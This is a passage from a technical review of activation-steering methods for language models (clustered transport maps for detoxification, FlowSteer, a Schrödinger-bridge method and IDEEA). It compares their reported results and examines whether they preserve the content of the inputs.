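Makarov compared it with a mean shift fitted to the same tokens, and with a control. The control has the same clusters and coupling, but its weights hardly depend on the token or the cluster sizes, so it moves every token by nearly the same vector, roughly the plain average of the displacements. The identity does not apply to a plain average. In the politics and cooking example, the plain average is 4 for the same-topic pairing and 2 for the crossed one.

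The table gives the average toxicity score at strength 3, where the mean shift adds three times the difference of means:

| | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.167 | 0.213 |
| Mean shift | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Nearly constant map | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| Selective map | 0.015 | 0.020 |

Across three random starts of the clustering, the selective map left 37% to 39% less toxicity than the mean shift on Gemma and 51% to 61% less on Granite. Its text was somewhat less fluent at equal strength. But the mean shift needed a higher strength to reach the same toxicity, and its perplexity was then worse than the selective map's. The advantage also appeared with two other toxicity classifiers on Granite, but with only one of them on Gemma. It held in 13 of 14 further comparisons on Gemma and all 14 on Granite. These comparisons covered other layers, other random starts, and models compressed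 to 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. A map fitted to the full-precision model worked on the 4-bit model without refitting.

The nearly constant map left about 30% less toxicity than the mean shift on both models without treating tokens differently, so the results do not establish that treating tokens differently reduces toxicity. The selective map did better still on Granite, but on Gemma it did not differ significantly from the nearly constant map. The two maps also differ in both the width of the weights and the use of cluster sizes, so comparing them does not isolate the cause. Makarov did not try a random pairing of the same clusters, or a single vector equal to the selective map's average move, either of which would have helped to separate the explanations.

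The coupling does matter once the weights are selective. At strength 3, the text collapsed into repeated fragments or drifted off topic when Makarov raised λ to the level in the CHaRS code. A large λ moves every source cluster towards nearly the same point, the target mean, as in the last row of the example. Each token then loses much of what distinguished its cluster from the others. Makarov suggests this as a possible cause but did not test it.

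The closest thing to a test of content is a relevance score, which measures the similarity between the embeddings of a continuation and its prompt. At equal strength, the selective map's continuations scored lower than the mean shift's in three of four comparisons, but at equal toxicity they scored slightly higher. These scores are weak evidence either way, because a continuation can stay close to the prompt's subject and still make a different claim.

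### Flows and bridges

A clustered map can mix only a limited number of displacements. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (Li, Bergner and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSteer, which can transform the activation space much more flexibly. FlowSteer is meant for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Its source activations come from steps where the model reconsiders or changes its approach, and its target activations come from steps that carry out the solution.

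Like the newer image translators, FlowSteer uses flow matching. In training, Li and colleagues pair the source and target activations in a batch by optimal transport. For each pair x₀ and x₁, they pick a random time t between 0 and 1 and train a network to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from t and the point (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁. Because optimal transport favours pairs that are already close, some velocities are nearly zero, and an activation that follows them stalls. To keep it moving, FlowSteer adds a push towards the target's average region, scaled by how much each coordinate varies.

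Li and colleagues pair steps within each batch by distance because this makes the velocities easier to learn. The rule does not require the two steps to come from the same mathematical problem.

FlowSteer matches the target distribution far more closely than a mean shift does. On the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ, the maximum mean discrepancy between source and target was 653 before steering, 540 after a linear method called SEAL and 60 after FlowSteer. The activations measured came from the same collection of problems as the training data, so the match may be looser on new problems.

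Accuracy on mathematics and coding problems indirectly tests whether steering preserves content, since each answer has to be right for its own problem. Averaged over five benchmarks, QwQ scored 81.4% without steering, 82.4% with SEAL and 87.1% with FlowSteer, which also used the fewest tokens of the three. If FlowSteer regularly replaced the content of one problem with that of another, accuracy should have fallen, although the model can still read the problem from other tokens because FlowSteer changes only the activations at the breaks between steps. The size of the gain over SEAL is uncertain because most of it comes from a benchmark of 30 competition problems, on which FlowSteer solved five more than SEAL in a single run.

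*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* uses a Schrödinger bridge to choose how activations should move. The bridge is the random movement closest to undirected random drift among all those that turn the source distribution into the target. On a finite sample, finding it leads to the same minimisation as step 2 of CHaRS, but with individual activations instead of clusters and the angle between them instead of ordinary distance. The steering field moves an activation towards nearby desired examples and away from nearby undesired ones, with weights that depend on the coupling.

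The angle therefore determines the pairing. The method's main safeguard is a gate that weakens or switches off steering when a prompt's activation lies far from the examples. The gate protects the content of inputs that the examples do not cover, such as an arithmetic question given to a model steered for truthfulness. It does not check whether the method maps a typical source input to its own counterpart.

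### IDEEA: pairing clusters by direction

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups the activations of individual attention heads, which are components of a layer, into two to six clusters on each side. It then considers every one-to-one pairing of these clusters and chooses the one whose displacements point in the most similar directions, measured by average cosine similarity.

This rule finds the right pairing if changing the style adds the same vector to every content. It fails in the earlier example where optimal transport swapped two contents. The true displacements in that example were (−2, 1) and (2, 1), with a cosine similarity of −0.6. The swapped pairing gives two displacements of (0, 1), with a similarity of 1, so IDEEA would also produce the swapped pairing.

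To steer an activation, IDEEA picks one displacement from the chosen set. One version uses the cluster nearest to the activation. The other, called "min-perp", uses the displacement with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation. Wang and colleagues intend this version to preserve the original meaning. It may limit how far steering turns the activation, but it chooses only among displacements fixed by the pairing, so if the pairing has swapped two topics, every available displacement reflects the swap.

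Wang and colleagues scored methods on TruthfulQA by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Across six models, min-perp raised this score by 34% on average, compared with 17% for the best competing method. On Llama2 7B, it reduced refusals such as "I have no comment" from 37% of answers to 8%, compared with 31% for a single-vector method. Wang and colleagues suggest that min-perp keeps an answer closer to the question's topic. The drop in refusals is consistent with that, but refusals could also fall if the model gave information about something slightly different from what was asked.

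They also tested a version without the pairing, in which each activation used the difference between its nearest target centre and its nearest source centre. This version scored lower than the nearest-cluster version on all six models, by 0.033 on average. This suggests that a fixed and consistent set of directions helps, but it does not show that the paired clusters have the same content.

### Closer matches and freer rearrangement

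A map that fits the target more closely usually has more freedom to rearrange the inputs. Let d(h) be the vector that steering adds to h. After steering, the difference between two activations h and k is

(h − k) + (d(h) − d(k)).

The second bracket is zero for a mean shift and small for CHaRS with its released toxicity settings. The small value helps preserve the arrangement of the inputs, but it also explains why CHaRS performs like a mean shift. The selective map's moves vary about 25 times as much. With such selective weights, a crossed pairing could move the politics cluster past the cooking cluster, as in the table above.

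A flow is still more flexible. In one dimension it cannot produce the mirror image 3 − x, because points would have to pass through one another. In two dimensions it can rotate a round cloud of points by 180° while shifting it, which sends (x₁, x₂) to (3 − x₁, −x₂) and matches the target distribution exactly. FlowSteer's training pairs favour short moves, which discourages such rotations, but a flow can still produce them.

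By the earlier counting argument, a closer match can also lose content without any such detour if the two sets contain topics in different proportions. In FlowSteer's data, steps that reconsider an approach probably come from hard problems more often than steps that carry out a solution do. A perfect match would then have to make some activations from hard problems resemble those from easier ones. The accuracy results suggest that this did little harm, at least when steering acts only at the breaks between steps.

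It is hard to judge how much content flexible maps lose in practice, because none of the three studies that cluster activations tested in its main experiments whether the paired clusters shared content. Abdullaev and colleagues labelled only the source clusters. Makarov listed the words in the toxic clusters and found that these clusters grouped tokens largely by their role in a sentence, not by the topic of the comment. The largest clusters held mostly function words, and those with the longest displacements held profanity and slurs. Pairing such clusters is therefore unlikely to preserve a comment's topic.

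Two of the studies already had suitable data for a test. Abdullaev and colleagues fitted their image maps to 512 captions and the same captions with style words added. Wang and colleagues steered political opinions using a dataset that pairs left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topic. One could count how many items in each source cluster have their known counterparts in each target cluster, and compare these counts with the method's coupling.
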